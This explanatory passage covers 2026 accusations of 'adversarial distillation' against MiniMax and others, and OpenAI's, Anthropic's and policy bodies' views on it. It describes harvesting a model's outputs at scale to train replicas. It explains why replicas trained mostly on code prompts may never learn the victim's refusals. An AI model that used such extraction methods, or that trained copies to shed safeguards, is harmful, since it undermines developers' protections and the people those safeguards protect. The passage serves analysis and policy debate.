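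When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax wanted the best available answers rather than a faithful copy of one particular model, because the two models' answers differ and a replica trained on both would be a mixture.

OpenAI's definition of adversarial distillation is similarly broad. It covers using one model's outputs to "train, reproduce, or improve another model", and only reproduction requires the two models to be alike. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House also made a claim about performance, saying in an April memo that such campaigns let foreign firms release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

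Anthropic, one of the accusers, says that models built this way are unlikely to keep the victim's safeguards. The forward KL gives a reason to expect this because it is averaged over the attacker's own prompts. If nearly all of those prompts ask for code, the training text contains few refusals, and a replica could reach a very low loss without learning when the victim refuses.

OpenAI's own tests are the closest thing to a controlled experiment. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued for protecting exact reasoning. According to the summary in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), students that learned from exact reasoning did better on coding and defensive security tasks than students that learned from summaries, after supervised fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning. The tests varied what the victim model reveals,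 not the distillation loss, and they don't show how the accused companies trained their models.

Both companies have a commercial interest, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports. The counts may still be right, but inferring distillation's effect from its volume requires caution. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body for AI safety, says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further. To answer that, researchers would need to compare the suspected copies with similar models that had no access to the victim's answers, as Stanton and colleagues did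 with image classifiers.
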